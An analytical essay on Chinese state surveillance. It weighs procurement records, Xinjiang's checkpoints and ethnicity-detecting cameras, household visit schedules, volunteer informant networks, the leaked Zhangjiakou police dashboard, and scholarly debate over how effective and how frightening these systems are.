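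The American Civil Liberties Union made this objection to American predictive policing in 2016, and Daragh Murray, a human rights lawyer at the University of Essex, told ChinaFile that many such programs "produce discriminatory outputs". The objection is especially strong for Xiangfang's module because officials choose what to call terrorism, and in Xinjiang they have applied the word to a wide range of ordinary behaviour. It is weaker for a list of fugitives, because police are looking for named people over specific crimes.

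Even if a flag only prompts an officer to take a closer look, the person flagged may have little protection. In Xinjiang, for example, a police system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines data about residents and flags some of them as threats. Human Rights Watch (2020) analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, whom the platform had apparently flagged. Officials then assessed them and sent them to political education camps. One woman, "Ms. T", was listed for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number, on which Human Rights Watch later reached her sister.

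Human Rights Watch concluded that the vast majority of those flagged had done nothing illegal or violent. The list covers only detainees, so it does not show how many flagged people officials cleared. But Ryan and colleagues report that early versions of the platform wrongly classified some people as high risk and that police had orders to follow it without question. Detention also makes such mistakes harder to expose, because nobody can observe what the person would have done if left alone.

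Poor accuracy may not trouble the authorities much. Noam Yuchtman, an economist who has studied Chinese surveillance, told The New York Times that frequent police visits can discourage unrest even if the predictions behind them are wrong. Zhang Yuqiao, a 74-year-old petitioner, told the paper that officers come to his house whenever he switches off his phone. Most of the software is simpler than Xiangfang's module. The New York Times found that systems based on police's existing beliefs were more common than systems that search for new threats. In 2020, for example, police in Nanning bought software to look for "more than three key people checking into the same or nearby hotels".

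*China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) analyses leaked documents from Geedge Networks, which makes a commercial version of China's internet censorship system. Geedge's researchers explored using large language models to combine people's movements, contacts and browsing into profiles of "harmful" individuals and predict what they might do. In 2024 they complained of "GPU limitations", a shortage of the chips used to train and run AI, and turned towards knowledge graphs, which store links between people, places and accounts.

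Benson and Goldstein credit American export controls with slowing this work and want them tightened. The timing is consistent with this, but a knowledge graph is a sensible tool for tracing contacts even when chips are plentiful, and the evidence comes from a single company. Benson and Goldstein acknowledge that the systems' present capabilities are unclear. Chip shortages may also matter less to police who use a finished model than to a company training its own. Many local police forces announced in 2025 that they had added the Chinese language model DeepSeek to their systems, often to evaluate risk and make predictions, according to Ryan and colleagues. The announcements show that police want such predictions, but not how often the predictions are right.

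### Ethnicity as a trigger

Local authorities in Gansu and Chongqing, along with the railway police, sought facial recognition that could determine a person's ethnicity. Several notices from Guangxi and Beijing were for systems that could tell specifically whether someone was Uyghur, and officials in a Fujian county wanted to monitor places where Uyghurs lived. Blacklist matching requires a stored photograph of a particular person, but this kind of software only has to estimate ethnicity from the face, so it could raise an alarm about a Uyghur student on her first day in Beijing even if the police had no record of her.

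In Shawan, officials planned to put 50 of the county's 70 facial recognition cameras, the equipment best able to identify people, in mosques. Nearly two-thirds of the county's residents are Han, China's majority group, while Kazakhs make up 18 percent and Uyghurs 5 percent. The mosque cameras would be only about 1 percent of all those planned, so most of the network would film the general public.

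Interest in ethnicity continued after the period Batke's dataset covers. Tatlow and Feng list "Identification of Non-Han Persons Including an Independent Alarm" among the terms connected with more recent procurement records from China's border regions. Ryan and colleagues also found state-funded laboratories building models for the minority languages Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, partly to monitor public opinion. Companies have little reason to invest in languages with so few speakers, so commercial models handle them poorly. One laboratory in Beijing also collects material from countries along China's Belt and Road trade routes, which could extend the monitoring to speakers abroad.

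Batke's 2022 essay on Xinjiang's technology industry, *In Xinjiang's Tech Incubators, Innovation Is Inseparable from Repression*, documented earlier versions of this work. In 2016, a regional government website praised software for monitoring Uyghur-language websites. The software could also recognise names and emotions. Such monitoring has been a goal for at least a decade, though language models should make it much more capable.

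### How different is Xinjiang?

Batke and Ohlberg argue that Xinjiang differs from the rest of China mainly in whom police target. Elsewhere, police concentrate on particular groups such as petitioners, migrants or former prisoners. In Xinjiang they target all members of certain ethnic and religious groups, using much the same technology and the same national programmes.

Other research supports the claim about technology. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the Integrated Joint Operations Platform's mobile app in 2019 and concluded that Xinjiang's systems were particularly intrusive but similar in basic design to those police planned across China. Some of the methods are older than the crackdown there. According to China Brief, the Ministry of Public Security launched a national database of drug users in 2006 that alerts nearby police when a listed person uses an ID card, for instance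 at a hotel. Officers can then find the person and demand a urine test. By 2008 a company was selling police software that rated Falun Gong practitioners by their "level of obsession", much as police in Xinjiang later rated Uyghurs as "safe", "average" or "unsafe".

The argument is weaker for Xinjiang's streets. Checkpoints cover the region, and small "convenience police stations" stand throughout its towns and cities. Batke and Ohlberg acknowledge that the checkpoints had no equivalent elsewhere in China and that the police stations existed only in Xinjiang and Tibet. At a checkpoint, people have to stop, show an ID card and face a camera, which gives police a clear, recent photograph with a name attached. With a police station nearby, officers can act on an alert within minutes. The same software is therefore more powerful in Xinjiang than in a city where people walk past the camera and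 the nearest officer is busy.

These differences may follow from the choice of target. Police who suspect a whole population have a reason to stop everybody, and Tibet, which has the same police stations, fits this explanation. So does the pandemic response in 2020, when local governments across China regarded everyone as a possible risk and quickly imposed digital checkpoints, making people scan codes with their phones before entering restaurants, banks and taxis. Batke and Ohlberg explain well why Xinjiang is different, but they understate how much the checkpoints and police add to the cameras in daily life there.

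Household visits are another part of life under surveillance that a comparison of equipment would miss. In her 2022 essay, Batke examined a 2017 catalogue of projects from the High-Tech Zone in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital. One entry was a grid management platform that would help workers keep to a schedule of visits:

- "Low-threat" households would get one visit every two months.
- "Basic" households would get one a month.
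- "Key work" households would get one every three days.
- "Key control" households would get one a day.

Over a year, that comes to six visits for a low-threat household and 365 for one under key control. No household was exempt, and even the mildest label described its members as a threat. The catalogue describes the platform's purpose and doesn't prove that workers kept to the schedule. Batke emphasizes that the zone listed such projects beside a "Geekspace" for entrepreneurs and a drone service, with no sign that officials saw them as fundamentally different. She warns companies working with Xinjiang's authorities on apparently harmless technology to keep this in mind.

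More recent contracts describe close monitoring in institutions as well as homes. In *Hardwired Repression*, a report for the Washington research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) found a 2024 contract for a vocational school in Yanqi, Xinjiang. The school was to get 15 Hikvision facial recognition devices for 796,900 renminbi, five for the cafeteria and ten for building entrances. The devices were to monitor all the students and send an alert with a photograph when one broke curfew. Critics have described vocational schools in the region as places of indoctrination and forced assimilation, so an attendance system has a more serious purpose there than it might elsewhere. Kondi cautions against drawing general trends from the case.

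A second C4ADS report, Kondi's *Monitoring the Frontier* (2026), is much broader, covering 346,298 procurement records from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Kondi concludes that the "same architecture" of surveillance underlies all four. This is useful evidence about Xinjiang, for which Batke had only 176 notices, but it cannot settle how Xinjiang compares with the rest of China, because Beijing has particular political worries about all four regions. Comparable records from a province such as Guangdong or Henan would be a better test.

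The new records also suggest that police are only some of the buyers. C4ADS counted a contract as surveillance if it contained at least two of 165 search terms, and found 368 such contracts in Xinjiang. *The Paper Trail of Repression* (Introvigne, 2026) reports that Public Security Bureaus were the listed buyer in 55 of them (15 percent). The police share in Batke's national dataset was about 65 percent, but ChinaFile had searched only for police and certain government and Party offices, so it would have missed the school in Yanqi.

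## What is known of the systems in use

Purchasing records do not show whether police installed the equipment or how they use it. Establishing this requires other evidence, such as later purchases, local news, accounts from people who encountered the system, or the software itself. Darren Byler combined several of these in his December 2020 ChinaFile article on Shawan, the Xinjiang county with the detailed surveillance plan.

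In December 2017, Shawan's police announced that Shenzhen Jiaxinjie Technology had won the bidding. The company was to receive 105 million renminbi to build the cameras, network and command centres, then 17.7 million a year for ten years to maintain them. The yearly fee comes to about 89 renminbi per resident, more than the Beijing district of Fengtai spent per resident on all surveillance in 2018. Some of the fee may be repayment for construction, because officials had planned the project as a public-private partnership.

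The police continued to buy equipment, seeking 82 iris scanners for 1.4 million renminbi in January 2018 and later 52 devices for photographing faces and 32 fingerprint machines for another 1.2 million. In one notice they wrote that they would use the system to track "detainees and people undergoing education transformation", meaning people in the re-education camps.

Byler also found signs that the system was operating. Shawan built 42 small "convenience police stations" in 2017, though the plan called for 77, and recruited at least 490 auxiliary officers. In 2019 the police noted that they still had to "debug" the system so that checkpoints would recognise every legal resident without a manual check, which suggests that the equipment was already in use. Byler concluded that the police had put significant parts of the design into operation, but he could not confirm that they had connected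 them as planned.

The maker of the software Shawan used is in dispute. The planning documents describe a system running on Face++, an algorithm made by Megvii. Megvii denies doing any business in Xinjiang beyond selling systems that connect hotel registration to the police. Jiaxinjie, which won the contract, could have obtained Face++ through a reseller or installed something else. IPVM reported in the same month as Byler's article that Megvii and Huawei had worked together on a "Uighur alarm". That report weakens Megvii's general defence but doesn't show which software Shawan used.

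### An alarm in Kuytun

Vera Zhou was a student at the University of Washington, where Byler taught, and belongs to the Hui, a Chinese Muslim group. In 2017, while she was visiting home in Kuytun, a town 64 kilometres from Shawan, police noticed that she had used a virtual private network, which she needed to open her university email. They held her for months without formal legal proceedings, then released her, forbade her to leave town and required her to get permission to visit other parts of it.

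In the summer of 2019 she went to a mall outside her police precinct, put her identity card on a scanner and looked into the camera. An alarm sounded at once and guards pulled her aside. Her neighbourhood watch unit let her go with a warning, and she returned to the United States that September.

Her account is good evidence that a checkpoint in a small Xinjiang town could recognise a former detainee and raise an alarm within moments. It is weaker evidence about facial recognition, because she had handed over her card and its number alone could have triggered the alarm. On such trips she had planned to pretend she had forgotten the card and act like a wealthy Han student who couldn't be bothered with mall security. This plan made sense only if the camera was unlikely to identify her without the card. But she came to believe that cameras at stations and on shopping streets could pick her out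 of a crowd, and she began staying at home.

### The people behind an alert

Xinjiang hired about 90,000 police contractors at the beginning of 2017. One of them, Baimurat, described the work in an online interview after fleeing to Kazakhstan, and Byler confirmed details of his story through an intermediary. Baimurat worked in Qitai, a county with 89 convenience police stations, where he and his colleagues watched monitors and faced punishment if they missed an alert. Later they stopped people in the street and plugged their phones into scanners that searched for up to 53,000 markers of Islamic or political activity. Cameras also recorded the contractors. One was sent to a camp because a camera had recorded him ignoring a note on a prison floor that read "get me out of here".

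Batke's 2024 ChinaFile investigation, *The Police’s Strength Is Limited, but the People’s Strength Is Boundless*, examines volunteer "vigilantes" and "safety promotion associations", which patrol streets, direct traffic and settle quarrels under police guidance. Guangdong's public security department said in 2022 that 670,000 people had joined nearly 200 such associations in the province. That is more than three times the size of the province's regular police force.

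Officials in Nancun, a township in Guangzhou, contracted with the local association to persuade petitioners to come home from Beijing. The association was also to watch the township's key persons around the clock during politically sensitive periods. There were 24 key persons in 2021, so watching them all would take 72 shifts a day, assuming one watcher per person and eight-hour shifts. On another occasion, the association was to pay people 150 to 180 renminbi a day for guard duty. At that rate, the watch would cost roughly 11,000 to 13,000 renminbi a day.

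Software can alert police when a petitioner buys a train ticket, but someone still has to go to Beijing and persuade her to return. Nancun's officials evidently did not trust cameras to do the watching, even though other towns in Guangdong were ordering hundreds of facial recognition cameras. The contract shows how the officials planned to divide the work, but not whether volunteers actually kept watch outside anyone's door at night.

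Police need the help because they are short of staff and money. Beijing caps the number of local government employees, and much of the country's large internal security budget goes to other bodies, including the courts and the paramilitary People's Armed Police. Stations have long filled the gap with lower-paid auxiliary officers. Volunteers cost even less, but Nancun still spent more than 9 million renminbi on its association between 2020 and 2023. Batke could see that figure only because of a quirk in the township's procurement rules, so the national cost is unknown.

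Technology also helps to organise the volunteers, which makes the electronic and human systems hard to separate. In 2023, a district in Henan paid almost 2.4 million renminbi for a platform that lets police send volunteers to a location and follow their progress, and lets the volunteers upload video and report "anti-terrorism clues".

### The Zhangjiakou dashboard

Marc Hofer, a German journalist who had worked in China, found the unprotected police system for Zhangjiakou, a city near Beijing that co-hosted the 2022 Winter Olympics. When he opened it in January 2026, the login page, titled "Dynamic Control Platform for Overseas Personnel", already contained a username and password. Writing as NetAskari in *Sharp Eyes*, he reported that the system had no live data. Its records were real, however, which surprised him because he had previously seen police dashboards full of invented data.

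| Part of the dashboard | Status | Reason for thinking so |
|---|---|---|
| Files on about 350 foreign journalists in Beijing around 2021 | Real | Hofer and another reporter found their own details |
| Photographs from ski-pass gates | Real, at least in part | Hofer recognised journalists he knew |
| "Risk level" for each person | Placeholder | Everyone scored 63 percent |
| Automatic reports | Unfinished | Stray formatting code ran through the text |
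| Live tracking | Demonstration | The site had no live feed |

The other reporter was Sophia Yan, formerly the London Telegraph's China correspondent. HRIC (2026), the newsletter of Human Rights in China, reports that the system held her passport number, mobile number and workplace. It also held 78 records of her at one intersection and records of her visits to supermarkets and subway stations. Such records are far stronger evidence than a tender, because somebody had to collect them with working cameras and match them to her name. But they don't show that Zhangjiakou's police could have followed her that day.

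All the press coverage relies on Hofer's copy of the data. The outside checks come from people who recognised themselves in it and from The New York Times, which investigated where the software came from. NDTV's *How China's Surveillance Network Follows Foreigners Into Their Homes* relays the newspaper's findings. Tender documents linked the platform to Origin Dynamic, a Beijing company that sells surveillance equipment to police and filed a patent for an almost identical system in 2023. The site held close to 12,000 entries, including records on more than 700 foreigners living in the city. Files on foreign students at a local university listed their religion, their marital status and the exact times cameras recorded them entering the campus.

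A log on the site listed recent logins from several police stations in Zhangjiakou and elsewhere. Nobody has established whether officers were using the platform or trying it out, or whether the developer was testing accounts in their names. By May the site had disappeared.

Hofer said in The Sydney Morning Herald's *The mysterious database that provides clues to China's foreign surveillance* that this was the first real view of how such records could work as one system, "even if this is just a demo of a test system". Zheng went further and wrote that software like this has made it obsolete for reporters to try to shake off police. The website was unfinished and gave everyone the same risk score, so it can't support that claim. It does show that police collect data from ordinary commercial gates, which Hofer had suspected was mostly a fantasy of Western commentators until he saw the ski passes.

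*A Surveillance Net Blankets China's Cities, Giving Police Vast Powers* (Mozur and Krolik, 2019) provides older evidence of data fusion in practice, describing authorities combining phone scanners with facial recognition. According to ChinaFile's summary of the reporting, governments in four provinces collected data from passing phones, and some could match it to faces from nearby cameras. Together with the Zhangjiakou records, this makes it fairly certain that police in some places can combine such data. It is much less clear how many officers can do so on an ordinary working day.

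### How well the systems work

Batke and Ohlberg wrote in 2020 that China's leaders "have not built an all-seeing, all-knowing panopticon". They argued that the authorities didn't need one, because the state already had perhaps the most invasive surveillance in the world and could control people without the most advanced predictive software.

Albert Fox Cahn, founder of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project in New York, said in an interview that companies competing for contracts probably overstated their products' accuracy and predictive powers. Samantha Hoffman, also interviewed, worried that the systems were being underestimated. She said that scholars of China tended to assume such systems were harder to build than they are, when officials were "actually already" building them.

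Both warnings have held up. At a police technology conference in Beijing in 2025, Wang found it hard to tell which advertised systems worked and which were hype. Yet some provinces have begun to share data, and NetAskari's *smart policing with chinese characters* describes a police handbook that sets out common protocols and database designs for the rest of the work.

Arrests are a poor measure of how well these systems work, because outsiders seldom learn how police found someone. Xu Zhiyong, a well-known civil rights lawyer, hid for nearly two months without using a mobile phone before police detained him in February 2020. A camera might have recognised him when he went out to exercise or eat, but an informant might also have reported him, or police might have followed a friend's phone. Maya Wang, a researcher at Human Rights Watch, told ChinaFile that finding proof that these systems led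 to an arrest is "like trying to find a needle in the sea". Failures are hidden too, since police don't announce when cameras miss a fugitive.

Crime figures are also a poor measure of whether the systems work. Local leaders need low numbers for promotion, and Jianhua Xu, a sociologist at the University of Macau, found police asking residents to ring the station directly so that minor cases would not be counted by the emergency hotline. Batke makes this point about volunteers, but it applies equally to cameras. If recorded crime falls after a town installs 300 cameras, the reason may be either that there is less theft or that less of it is being recorded.

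Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, thinks observers overestimate the role of technology in China's surveillance. In *Piercing the Veil of Secrecy* (Pei, 2024), he estimates that China has only 60,000 to 100,000 domestic secret police, or one for every 14,000 to 23,000 people. East Germany's Stasi had one full-time employee for every 165. He argues that ordinary police stations and informants compensate for the small force, and in an interview, *Minxin Pei* (Cheung, 2024), he puts the number of informants at up to 15 million. He says targets can wear a mask or wrap a phone in foil, but they can't tell which colleague is reporting on them.

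Pei's evidence is also biased, because he relies heavily on local yearbooks, in which officials list their achievements. Police bureaus have as much reason to exaggerate their informant networks as companies have to exaggerate their software. By Pei's account, only about 3 percent of the information from the most numerous type of informant concerns people such as dissidents and Falun Gong practitioners, and the rest is about society in general.

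His examples of evasion are also less reassuring than they sound. One man in The New York Times's reporting turns off his phones, pays in cash and buys several train tickets to false destinations. These tricks may work, but few people could keep them up for long, and a petitioner can draw a police visit just by turning off a phone. Hats may not help much either, because Hikvision now sells software that can search footage for a person in a red hat.

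Pei told Cheung that technology makes China's system more effective than the Stasi, because police in Shanghai can locate a visitor from Beijing as soon as she turns on her phone. But he doubts that the system can find threats the police don't already know about. The protests against pandemic lockdowns in late 2022, which caught Beijing by surprise, support his view. Pei blames part of the slow response on something better cameras would not have fixed: the protests started on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty and Shanghai had to wait for instructions.

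He adds that the system suits a calm country. Police blacklists cover about 1 percent of the population, and he thinks that doubling the share could overwhelm the people watching them. Local governments pay 85 percent of the domestic security budget and are short of money. Cameras on dusty streets also need constant cleaning. The evidence suggests that police are good at following a known person who carries a phone and an identity card, but much worse at noticing someone new and at acting quickly when many people become a concern at once.

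### Fear and public opinion

Surveillance can change what people do even when it works badly. Xiao Qiang, who studies technology and human rights at the University of California, Berkeley, told ChinaFile that people who know the government collects their data "internalize fear" and censor themselves, for instance on WeChat. Alison Sile Chen-Zhao, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, similarly told Wang five years later that surveillance need not be very accurate "to have the desired effect".

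Vera Zhou's decision to stay at home is consistent with a fear of being watched. But such fear depends on people knowing that someone may be watching, and many don't. Pei thinks most of the population is unaware of much of the surveillance, and some officials want to keep it that way. Batke and Ohlberg found notices asking for equipment that police could control remotely "to enhance the concealment of use". Byler told them that outside Xinjiang the people targeted generally know about the surveillance, while others either don't notice it or feel safer. In Xinjiang, he said, rumours make the technology seem better than it is. The deterrent is therefore probably strong for petitioners, activists and much of Xinjiang's population, and much weaker for an office worker in Hangzhou.

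In a 2019 survey by the Nandu Personal Information Protection Research Centre in Beijing, about two-thirds of respondents agreed that facial recognition had made places such as stations, campuses and shopping areas safer. But 80 percent worried about lax data security, and 57 percent worried that someone could track their whereabouts. The first two figures imply that nearly half the respondents must have both thought the technology improved safety and worried about data security.

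People chose to take part in the survey online, so the results can't represent the whole country, and some respondents may have been wary of criticising the authorities. The questions were also more about safety and data leaks than politics. Still, the worry about data security was reasonable, since the Zhangjiakou site protected hundreds of people's passport details with a password that it gave to every visitor.

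### One goal or several

Batke and Ohlberg's report describes officials using surveillance for several purposes, though near the end it says they are "pursuing a single goal", which is to keep citizens under near-constant watch. In Raoyang, a county in Hebei, officials spent more than 191 million renminbi on surveillance, nearly twice what Shawan's system cost to build, apparently as a means of stopping a gang that was stealing oil and gas. They might well have bought less if the thefts had stopped. Officials elsewhere were obeying a mandate from above or looking for fugitives.

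The claim describes where the purchases lead better than what officials intended. A camera that Raoyang bought to catch thieves can also film a petitioner, and once the county connects it to a shared police platform, officers elsewhere may be able to use it for purposes that Raoyang never considered. Such connections are national policy. Equipment bought for different local aims can therefore end up serving a common system. Batke and Ohlberg show this convincingly, but they don't show that every official who signed a contract had such a system in mind.

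Other governments have similar motives. Cahn told ChinaFile that a "proactive panopticon", which tries to predict who is dangerous, is becoming more common worldwide as computing gets cheaper. Many countries could afford one but have held back for legal, political or social reasons. Cahn said China differs because "there's no countervailing price to doing so openly". Daragh Murray, the human rights lawyer, put more weight on what happens after the software flags someone, since Chinese police use it within a wider system of repression.

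Cahn's argument explains a difference in openness that camera counts don't show. According to Wang, New York's police have been criticized for using tracking technology, often without disclosing it. A department that expects lawsuits and hostile council hearings has a reason to keep quiet. Chinese police could post their plans on a public website and invite bids. But "no price" is a little too strong if, as ChinaFile suspects, officials in Xinjiang took down notices because of press coverage.
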